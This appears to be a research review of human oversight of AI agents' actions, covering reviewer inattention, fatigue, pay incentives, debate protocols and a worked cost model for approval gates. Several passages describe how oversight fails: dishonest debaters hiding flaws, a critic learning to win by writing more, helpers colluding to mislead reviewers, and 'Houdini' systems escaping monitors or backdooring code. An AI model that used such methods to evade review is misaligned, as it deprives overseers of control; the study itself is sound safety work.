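*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used data from earlier experiments to test whether attention has a fixed capacity, in which case a larger reward should not improve accuracy. In one experiment, people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. They were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned a 5% chance of a cash prize, and 75% of the time when it earned a 95% chance. Most of the other tasks gave the same result, but judging angles did not, perhaps because extra effort does not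 help much there. So attention does respond to reward, at least in short visual tasks, although in the ball task a 19-fold increase in the chance of winning raised accuracy by only eight percentage points.

The 9.55 in the example is the reviewer's own loss from a miss, which may be far smaller than the loss to everyone else. If she bore the higher of Turan's two losses, 50, she would catch practically every harmful action even when only 1% of actions are harmful. The model is too optimistic here because it assumes she can get any information equally easily, even information that her screen does not show.

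### Rare errors in experiments

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students knew the share of blast cells in each block. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average.

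As in the table, people missed more blasts and raised fewer false alarms when blasts were rarer. But the same pattern would appear if they looked just as carefully and only required stronger evidence before answering "blast". The experiment therefore supports the model's prediction about errors more than its explanation of them.

At 10%, when Epping and colleagues took the majority answer of up to seven people, the miss rate rose with the size of the group. A majority improves on its members only if each is right more often than wrong. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions, their majority misses about 10%, but if each misses 51.1%, the majority misses slightly more than that. Stopping an action whenever any one reviewer objects would avoid this problem but would also block more harmless actions.

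The second study tested a remedy on a commercial platform for medical labelling. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed blast cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers, which it used to give workers feedback and determine their rewards. When the share of these feedback images showing blast cells rose from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer blast cells in the unlabelled images, where the share stayed at 20%. Asking workers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

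Organisations that seed errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate may overestimate it. If seeded errors make her expect more harm, she will catch a larger share of it than she would in an ordinary week without them.

Reviewers may pay closer attention only briefly after they see a failure. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code had a hidden defect, and in two others it visibly failed a check. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When the hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24, but when a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. If they had learned from the failure that the agent was unreliable, one good result should not have made them forget it. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, though, and across the whole study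 participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

### When advice replaces looking

AI advice can change what a reviewer expects before she looks. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) combines such advice with rational inattention. In its model, a person receives advice, updates her beliefs correctly, decides how much effort to put into learning more, and then acts. The paper judges the result by the quality of her final decision, without counting her effort.

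They prove that when there are only two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, even when it leads people to gather less information themselves. Suppose an AI system sorts 1,000 actions for the reviewer with the parameters above, into 800 of which 1% are harmful and 200 of which 21% are harmful. She now approves the 800 without reading them and studies the 200, and the information she gathers herself falls by about three-quarters, from 89 bits to 21. She misses 8.7 harmful actions instead of 10 and needlessly stops 98 harmless ones instead of 95. By her own weighting of these errors, her total loss falls by about 5%.

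With three states, advice can do harm. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient:

| Condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 |

Without advice, the doctor runs tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, where not treating a patient is worth 0. Suppose an AI system identifies every severe case without error. She treats those patients at once. For the others, treatment looks worse on average than no treatment, and further tests no longer seem worth running. She therefore sends them all home, including the mild cases she would sometimes have found and treated without the advice. The average value of her decisions falls to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%.

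The doctor is better off, because she saves 0.244 in testing costs. The only people worse off are those who care about her decisions and not her effort, which describes many employers and most patients. An approval prompt that flags one well-understood danger could have the same effect on a reviewer who would otherwise have looked for several kinds of danger. Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice is possible, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it.

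An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides some support for the drop in effort. Participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. These results support the assumption that people look less when given advice more than the assumption that they update correctly, which the two-state guarantee depends on.

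People also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, when they accept a system's wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the system did not report it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, although the information they needed was in front of them. The error rate alone does not show whether a pilot trusted the system too much or reasonably saved effort because the system was usually right.

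Over time, reliance may also make checking more difficult. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who use automation lose the skills they need to oversee it, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. In a rational inattention model, losing skill means that each bit of information takes more effort to acquire. If that effort doubled for the reviewer in the example, her best catch rate at a harmful share of 5% would fall from 80% to 32%.

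### The contracting paradox

An employer could pay the reviewer to care more about misses. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as the AI system improves, a result they called the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version. The AI system's output is wrong with probability p. Checking it takes the reviewer effort c and corrects an error with probability q. Her employer can see whether the final output is right, but not how hard she worked, and pays her R for each right output.

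If she passes everything on unread, she is still paid for a share 1 − p of the outputs. Checking raises her expected pay by only pqR, so she checks only if

R ≥ c / (pq)

In the running case, two minutes of checking might be worth $1 to the reviewer, or $30 an hour, and she catches 80% of errors:

| Agent's error rate | Pay per right output | Approximate pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $750 |
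| 1% | $125 | $3,750 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $37,500 |

Nearly all of this money rewards the agent's accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p under any scheme that is linear in the number of correct outputs, including one that checks only a random sample. Pay must also grow under more complicated schemes, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it grows with log(1/p), which rises by a factor of about 2.3 between the first and last rows of the table, while 1/p rises by a factor of 50. This is a lower bound, so a scheme that pays this little may not exist.

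The paradox also depends on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. Suppose the employer could fine the reviewer $25 for each error she lets through when p is 5%, and $1,250 when p is 0.1%. A reviewer who checks would expect to pay $0.25 per action in fines in both cases, so pay of $1.25 per action would cover her effort and her fines. But few people would accept a job that pays $1.25 per action and fines them $1,250 for one mistake.

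Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a rational firm might do instead: adopt the AI system later, use it without review and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also points out that oversight costs less when people can tell where the system is likely to fail. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, but all its errors are in a recognisable tenth of its actions, the error rate there is 10%. The employer can then pay $12.50 for each correct output in that tenth, instead of $125 for every correct output.

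Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer shows the reviewer a wrong output on a random share ρ of tasks and pays her a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is just over $25, checking is worth her while however reliable the agent is, and the bonuses cost the employer about $1 per action. The scheme works only if she cannot tell planted errors from real ones, so they suggest reusing the AI system's own past mistakes. At an approval gate, a reviewer who stopped everything would collect every bonus, so she would also have to lose something for each needless stop.

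*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that, under incentives of this kind, arbitrarily small differences in people's ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. At an error rate of 5% and pay of $26 per right output, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors checks everything, while one who catches 70% checks nothing and would need about $28.60 per right output to start checking.

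### Tennis umpires under review

The contracting paradox assumes that people do less when a machine already ensures that most results are right. Professional tennis offers a test with the roles reversed, since the machine corrects the person. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, could overturn it in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' original calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 matches with it.

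Umpires showed no sign of taking less care when their calls could be reviewed. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But review provided limited backup, since challenges corrected only 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls in this range. Umpires also faced public embarrassment, which reviewers at an approval gate rarely face.

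The mix of errors changed under Hawk-Eye review. The rate of mistaken "in" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm out rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm in fell by 4.1 points. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, and if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, which invites an argument. Umpires seem to have avoided the error that was more unpleasant to have corrected. However, tournaments did not adopt review at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without it, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically clear.

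This supports the assumption that the consequences a person faces determine which errors she makes. If a reviewer hears complaints whenever she stops an action needlessly but seldom learns that an action she approved was harmful, she has a similar reason to approve doubtful cases.

Almog and colleagues also calculated how an organisation would misjudge the value of review if it assumed that review doesn't change people's behaviour. If both kinds of error are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the change in umpires' behaviour justifies spending about 32% more on review than a calculation that ignores it would. If a mistaken "in" call that stands is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, ignoring the change makes review look more valuable than it is.

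### A simulated reviewer who tires

Rational inattention says nothing about tiredness, since the price of a bit is the same at the end of the day as at the start. Turan instead assumes that a reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions, n, she has already reviewed:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

She makes no mistakes on her first C reviews, loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, and settles at 20%. With a capacity C of 25, she gets there at the 65th review. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions of a coding agent, 83 of which needed either approval or blocking, and varied the share that an automatic guard sent to the reviewer, called the escalation rate:

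| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaked at an escalation rate of 64% to 72%. The simulation involved no people, and Turan acknowledges that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve. With a reviewer who never tired, safety would be highest at full escalation. These rates are also specific to this test, since two-thirds of the actions were dangerous and Turan chose many of them to be hard for the guard.

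The order of review matters as much as the curve. In Turan's formula, a review can lower the reviewer's reliability only on later reviews. If she could review the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would never let more harmful actions through, because she would still catch a fifth of any harmful ones among them. The peak arises when routine actions come before dangerous ones, as they will whenever an agent has to wait for each approval before it continues.

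The same formula gives a different result for the running case, where the reviewer chooses which actions to review at random. With a capacity of 50, she would stop about 5.2 harmful actions a day instead of 9.6. Her last 150 reviews, which take five hours, would account for only 1.5 of those 5.2, but they would not make the outcome worse.

Turan separately measured how far reviewers disagree about which actions are risky, using three language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers. They labelled the same 125 actions and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One labelled 87 actions safe and another only 45. The score measures how much the instructions changed a model's labels, and disagreement among human reviewers could be larger or smaller.

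There is little human evidence on the curve, and nobody seems to have fitted one to people who approve agents' actions. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Six tasks are too few to tire anyone as 240 approvals might, but the improvement counts against a model in which every review makes the next one worse, because feedback and practice can outweigh fatigue, at least for a while.

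Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code. Even 5.8 minutes is almost three times what the reviewer in the running case has for each action.

An organisation that sees its catch rate fall needs to know the cause, because the remedies can conflict. Shorter shifts help a tired reviewer, but not one who has stopped looking because she never finds anything. Planted errors give her something to find, but if they make up 5% of her queue, they take up 12 of her 240 daily reviews and tire her a little sooner.

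## Whether AI assistance can raise the limits of human review

A reviewer with little time might catch more harmful actions if another AI system did some of the checking. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems that are too fast or too capable for them to check alone. The method with the most theory behind it is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right.

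### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for training AI systems. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In one of their examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until one side has no convincing reply, so she doesn't have to think of the passport herself or compare every destination.

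Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. Where the claim is false, training would reward the debater that lies better.

Under the proposal, an agent that acts in the world would be trained with one debate per action, and a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of the debates. Once trained, the agent can act without debating. The proposal is therefore mainly about training feedback, although a second system could also argue against each action before a human reviewer decides whether to approve it.

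### Checking one step of a long calculation

Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers from 1 to 1,024. There are 172, and her count is one too high because she included 1,023, which is 3 × 341. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test all 1,024.

Under the rules, Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 97 in the lower half and 76 in the upper, and the judge checks that these add up to 173. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to the upper one. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After ten splits only the number 1,023 is left, and the judge finds that it isn't prime. The judge has done ten additions and tested one number. With about a million numbers, the judge would need twenty additions and still only one test. Alice could move her error to a different number, but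 she couldn't get rid of it. If she had claimed 172 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no error to point to.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge has to read when one debater writes out the result of every elementary step and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits: the location of the disputed step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, reading them would take a little over two seconds, not counting the time the judge needs to understand them.

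### What complexity theory promises

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory they require. A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps she takes is at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. A judge with this limit can answer the questions in the class P on her own. If an AI system proposes a solution for her to check, she can answer those in NP, which include large puzzles that are easy to check once filled in.

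Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets the judge answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Two perfect players can settle this by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

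The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

For precisely defined calculations, a single AI system can prove the same range of results to a judge as two debating systems can. That guarantee fails when the calculation depends on something nobody can write as a formula, such as human judgement. Adding a second debater restores the guarantee, but Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate then needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful.

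They show that one system is enough if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the human answers wrong, because the judge can then rely on spot checks. For example, the conclusion might be overturned only if more than 5% of the answers were wrong. If that many were wrong, 60 random checks would find at least one error about 95% of the time. Much of their protocol prevents the AI system from changing its record after it learns which answers the judge will check.

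### Arguments whose flaw is too costly to find

In the original theorem, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays constant as the task grows, so a person checking a draft contract would judge the same number of sentences however long it was. However, a debater has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could have checked given enough time.

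Debaters who break a problem down during the debate can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, but it is the product of two very large primes. Both she and her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows she is wrong. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which one. This is so slow for large numbers that the RSA encryption system relies on its difficulty. Bob therefore has to guess, and he will almost certainly choose an interval without a factor and lose, even though he was right that the number is not prime.

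Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early debate experiments without anyone designing it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by having Bob give probabilities for Alice's claims instead of requiring him to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a claim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

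Suppose Alice divides her argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob maintains that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

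An honest Bob can then hold his own on average without much more computing power than Alice, as long as each split is small. Part of his cost grows eightfold with every additional claim in a split. An honest Alice can also win, but only with an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A conclusion supported by two-thirds of the studies on a drug meets this condition. A proof with 100 essential steps does not, because even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to fail if exactly one step is always wrong. (The first version of the theorem contained an error, which a revision in July 2026 corrected with a new definition of this stability.)

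The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. At an approval gate, the protocol would stop more harmless actions.

### How judges do in practice

The theorems assume a judge who answers the last small question correctly, and experiments show that people often don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, on scientific topics that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned statement, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

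The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages imply 53 right answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting them discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than for typical rhetoric.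 However, a debater trained to win would select its arguments in much the same way.

Training has already produced this behaviour. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model both solved mathematics problems and acted as a critic, and a weaker model judged. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

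A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker AI judge, on programming and logic tasks. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

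People who receive help may check less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI system had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people and found that those with assistance corrected the AI system's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Because an overseer is meant to catch those errors, average accuracy can overstate the benefit of assistance.

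### Overseeing through a chain of systems

If an AI system can oversee one slightly stronger than itself, a chain of such systems might let people oversee one that is much stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. Language models played games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, called Houdini. Each model received one rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

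1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game is flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of steps in the chain:

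| Game | What happens | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides between two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A Guard inspects a program for hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do far better than the other games partly because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

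In the chain, each system that a Guard successfully oversees becomes the Guard for the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities. Suppose the target is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, and each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. The formula then gives these chances of overall success:

| Steps | Game favours neither side | Game favours the Guard by 600 points |
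|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 80% |

Extra steps make each contest easier but add chances to fail, so they help only when the game favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best in games that favour Houdini. When Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, the best number of steps grows with the gap in general ability between them.

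This advice assumes that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. If the Guards all share a blind spot, multiplying their separate success rates gives the wrong answer. The chain also assumes, less plausibly, that a system is trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. In Backdoor Code, a Guard can win by noticing hidden behaviour in one program, which does not make the model that wrote the program fit to guard the next model. Azevedo also objects that the measurements come without a theory of how to allocate oversight.

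These methods remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### When a helper adds information

By the data processing inequality, processing what is on the reviewer's screen cannot add information about whether an action is harmful. Debate is consistent with this. In the prime-number example, the question already determines the answer, so a debater has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense to remove. The judge lacks the time to calculate the answer, and entropy does not measure how much calculation an answer requires.

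A helper can assist the reviewer in the same way when she has the evidence but can't get through all of it. If she has the agent's 10,000-word log, pointing her to the one line that matters adds nothing to the log but may improve her verdict. In the running case, her verdict supplies only 0.089 of the 0.286 bits in question. If the log contains the rest, a helper could bring her closer to 0.286 bits without any evidence of its own.

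When the information isn't on the reviewer's screen, the helper has to get it elsewhere. Arguing about a command that deletes a folder won't reveal whether there is a backup, but a helper with access to the backup system can check. Irving and colleagues similarly note that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. Suppose a helper checks each action against separate records and makes mistakes at the same rates as the reviewer, but independently of her. Together their verdicts supply 0.155 bits, compared with 0.089 bits if the helper copied her verdict.

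Earlier experiments fit this account. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped judges when debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, and it helped less when the judges could read the text too.

But if only the helper has seen the evidence, the reviewer has to trust its report. A helper that shares the agent's aims could mislead her, just as an agent can when it labels its own actions. She can reduce this risk by asking for a record she can open herself, such as the backup's entry in the storage system. She still relies on the helper to find the right record, but she can check what the record contains without trusting the helper's description of it.

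This protects her from false reports but not from a helper that fails to mention a missing backup. A second helper that gains by exposing the first one's omissions could tell her about the backup if it has the same access to the records. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Even without cooperating, two copies of one model, like the debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, may both overlook the missing backup, and then the reviewer never learns that it is missing.

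## How much oversight the models call for in one worked case

The models differ widely on how many of an agent's actions a reviewer should examine, even in the same workplace. In the running case, the agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them harmful. One reviewer can examine 240 a day, and she stops 80% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones she sees. The figures below use these assumed numbers and some assumed prices to illustrate how the models work. A real organisation would have to use its own.

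### Coverage with and without a risk score

Under the coverage rule, reviewers have to check a random 75% of actions to cut the harmful share from 5% to 2%, and every action to cut it to 1%. At two minutes each, 750 reviews take 25 hours, slightly more than three people can do in a working day, and 1,000 reviews take more than four people. One reviewer can check 24% of actions, which leaves about 40 harmful ones, or 4% of the total.

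Suppose instead that 45 of the 50 harmful actions are among the 200 with the highest risk scores. She stops 36 of them by reviewing those 200, which leaves 14 harmful actions, or 1.4% of all actions, and she has 80 minutes to spare. Random review would have to cover 90% of all actions to stop as many. If the top 200 held only 20 of the harmful actions, she would stop 16 and leave 34.

The assumed catch rate matters just as much, and 80% may be too high. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed. Because they were in a test environment, the testers had less to lose than people working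 on their own code. But at a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing all 1,000 actions in the running case would still leave 43 harmful ones, so no review rate could meet the 2% target.

### When a review pays for itself

The coverage rule takes the target as given. A break-even rule instead compares the cost of each review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a harmful action that goes ahead costs 1,000, a review costs 5, and a wrongly blocked action costs 20. The harmful action then costs 50 times as much as the wrongly blocked one, which matches the higher of Turan's two ratios.

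If an action has a probability p of being harmful, reviewing it prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 1,000 × p. It costs 5 for the reviewer's time, plus 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p) for the chance of blocking a harmless action. With H for the cost of harm, k for a review, B for a wrong block, c for the catch rate and f for the false-block rate, review pays when

p > (k + fB) / (cH + fB)

Here that is 7/802, or about 0.9%.

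Without a risk score, every action has a 5% chance of being harmful, so under the rule all 1,000 should be reviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same all-or-nothing result with a simpler formula: an organisation should review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. With the score, the top 200 actions have an average risk of 22.5%, far above the threshold, and the other 800 have an average risk of about 0.6%, just below it. Reviewing those 800 would stop four harmful actions and save 4,000, but cost 4,000 in reviewers' time and 1,590 in wrongly blocked actions.

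The combined loss from harm, reviews and wrong blocks is about 15,300 a day under the top-200 policy, compared with 16,900 when every action is reviewed and 42,100 when 240 are reviewed at random. So most of the gain comes from choosing the right actions to review, and whether anyone reviews the rest matters much less.

The recommended number of reviews is very sensitive to the cost assigned to a harmful action. If that cost were 1,400 instead of 1,000, reviewing the other 800 actions would also be worthwhile, and the recommended number would jump from 200 to 1,000. Averaging the risk over all 800 can also be misleading. If three of the five harmful actions among them were in the next 100 in the ranking, those 100 would have an average risk of 3% and would be worth reviewing.

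The best review rate also depends on how errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* multiplies the harm from each unreviewed action by 1 + βa, where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews and β measures how strongly errors build on one another. With this multiplier, an intermediate review rate can be best. If the formula is applied to the 800 low-scoring actions and only the harm that review could prevent is counted, the best choice is to review none of them when β is below about 0.2 and about 87% of them when β is 1.5.

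The cost of a review may itself depend on how busy the reviewer is. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose reviews delay its other work. Reviewers choose how long to look at each draft, and each further minute removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. In this model, a draft is worth checking when its risk exceeds

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, κ the rate at which review removes risk, and K the cost of a missed error. Above this threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the risk. A longer queue raises θ, so reviewers check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. In one numerical example, a riskier mix of drafts lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers became more selective just as more of the drafts were bad.

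Under the same model, if the reviewer uses her spare 80 minutes to examine 40 of the low-scoring actions, she can expect to stop 0.2 more harmful ones. If she instead spends an extra 24 seconds on each of the top 200, her catch rate rises to about 86%, and she can expect to stop 2.5 more. The second estimate assumes that looking longer keeps helping, but Bartolucci and Vivo allow for errors that no amount of review will find.

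### A tired reviewer and a strategic agent

Reviewing all 1,000 actions looks only slightly more expensive than reviewing the top 200, but that comparison assumes there are enough fresh reviewers. One person reviewing them all in eight hours would have about 29 seconds per action. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

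Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls to 20% after her first 240 reviews. If she reviews everything in order of arrival, she stops 9.6 harmful actions among the first 240 and 7.6 among the other 760, or about 17 in total. She would stop 36 by reviewing only the 200 riskiest actions. The order matters, as in Turan's simulation. If she reviewed everything but took the riskiest actions first, she would stop about 37.

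If a strategic agent can make all its harmful actions look routine, they fall among the 800 low-scoring actions, and reviewing the top 200 stops none of them. With a penalty of nine times the agent's gain, deterrence requires random checks on just over 12.5% of those 800, or about 100 actions. Adding the top 200 brings the total to 300 reviews, or ten hours of work, which is too much for one person. The reviewer could instead review only the 130 riskiest actions and check the other 870 at random at the same rate. Alternatively, she could keep reviewing the top 200, and her 40 spare reviews would be enough for the random checks if the penalty were a little over 24 times the gain.

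| Policy | Reviews a day | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random choice | 240 | 40.4 |
| Coverage rule, 2% target | 750 | 20 |
| Coverage rule, 1% target | 1,000 | 10 |
| Break-even rule, no risk score | 1,000 | 10 |
| Break-even rule, with risk score | 200 | 14 |
| Everything in order of arrival, tired reviewer | 1,000 | 32.8 |
| Deterrence alone | just over 125 | 0 if all harm is deliberate, 45 if none is |
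| Risk score plus deterrence | just over 300 | 13.5 if none of the harm is deliberate |

The rate of human review at the companies that build the most capable agents is far below any rate in the table. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from published figures that people there review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. If people reviewed a random 0.01% of activity and caught 80% of the violations in it, deterrence would need a penalty of about 12,500 times the gain from a violation. But the monitors choose what people see, so the reviews are not random, and nearly all the protection depends on the monitors.

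### Whether better agents need less oversight

Suppose the agent improves, and the organisation wants harmful actions that go ahead to make up at most 1% of all proposed actions. The table shows the coverage rule, the deterrence rate and the pay that makes checking worthwhile for the reviewer. Instead of a fixed 80% catch rate, the third column uses the rate for the rationally inattentive reviewer, who catches 80% of harmful actions when they make up 5% of the total and 44% when they make up 2%.

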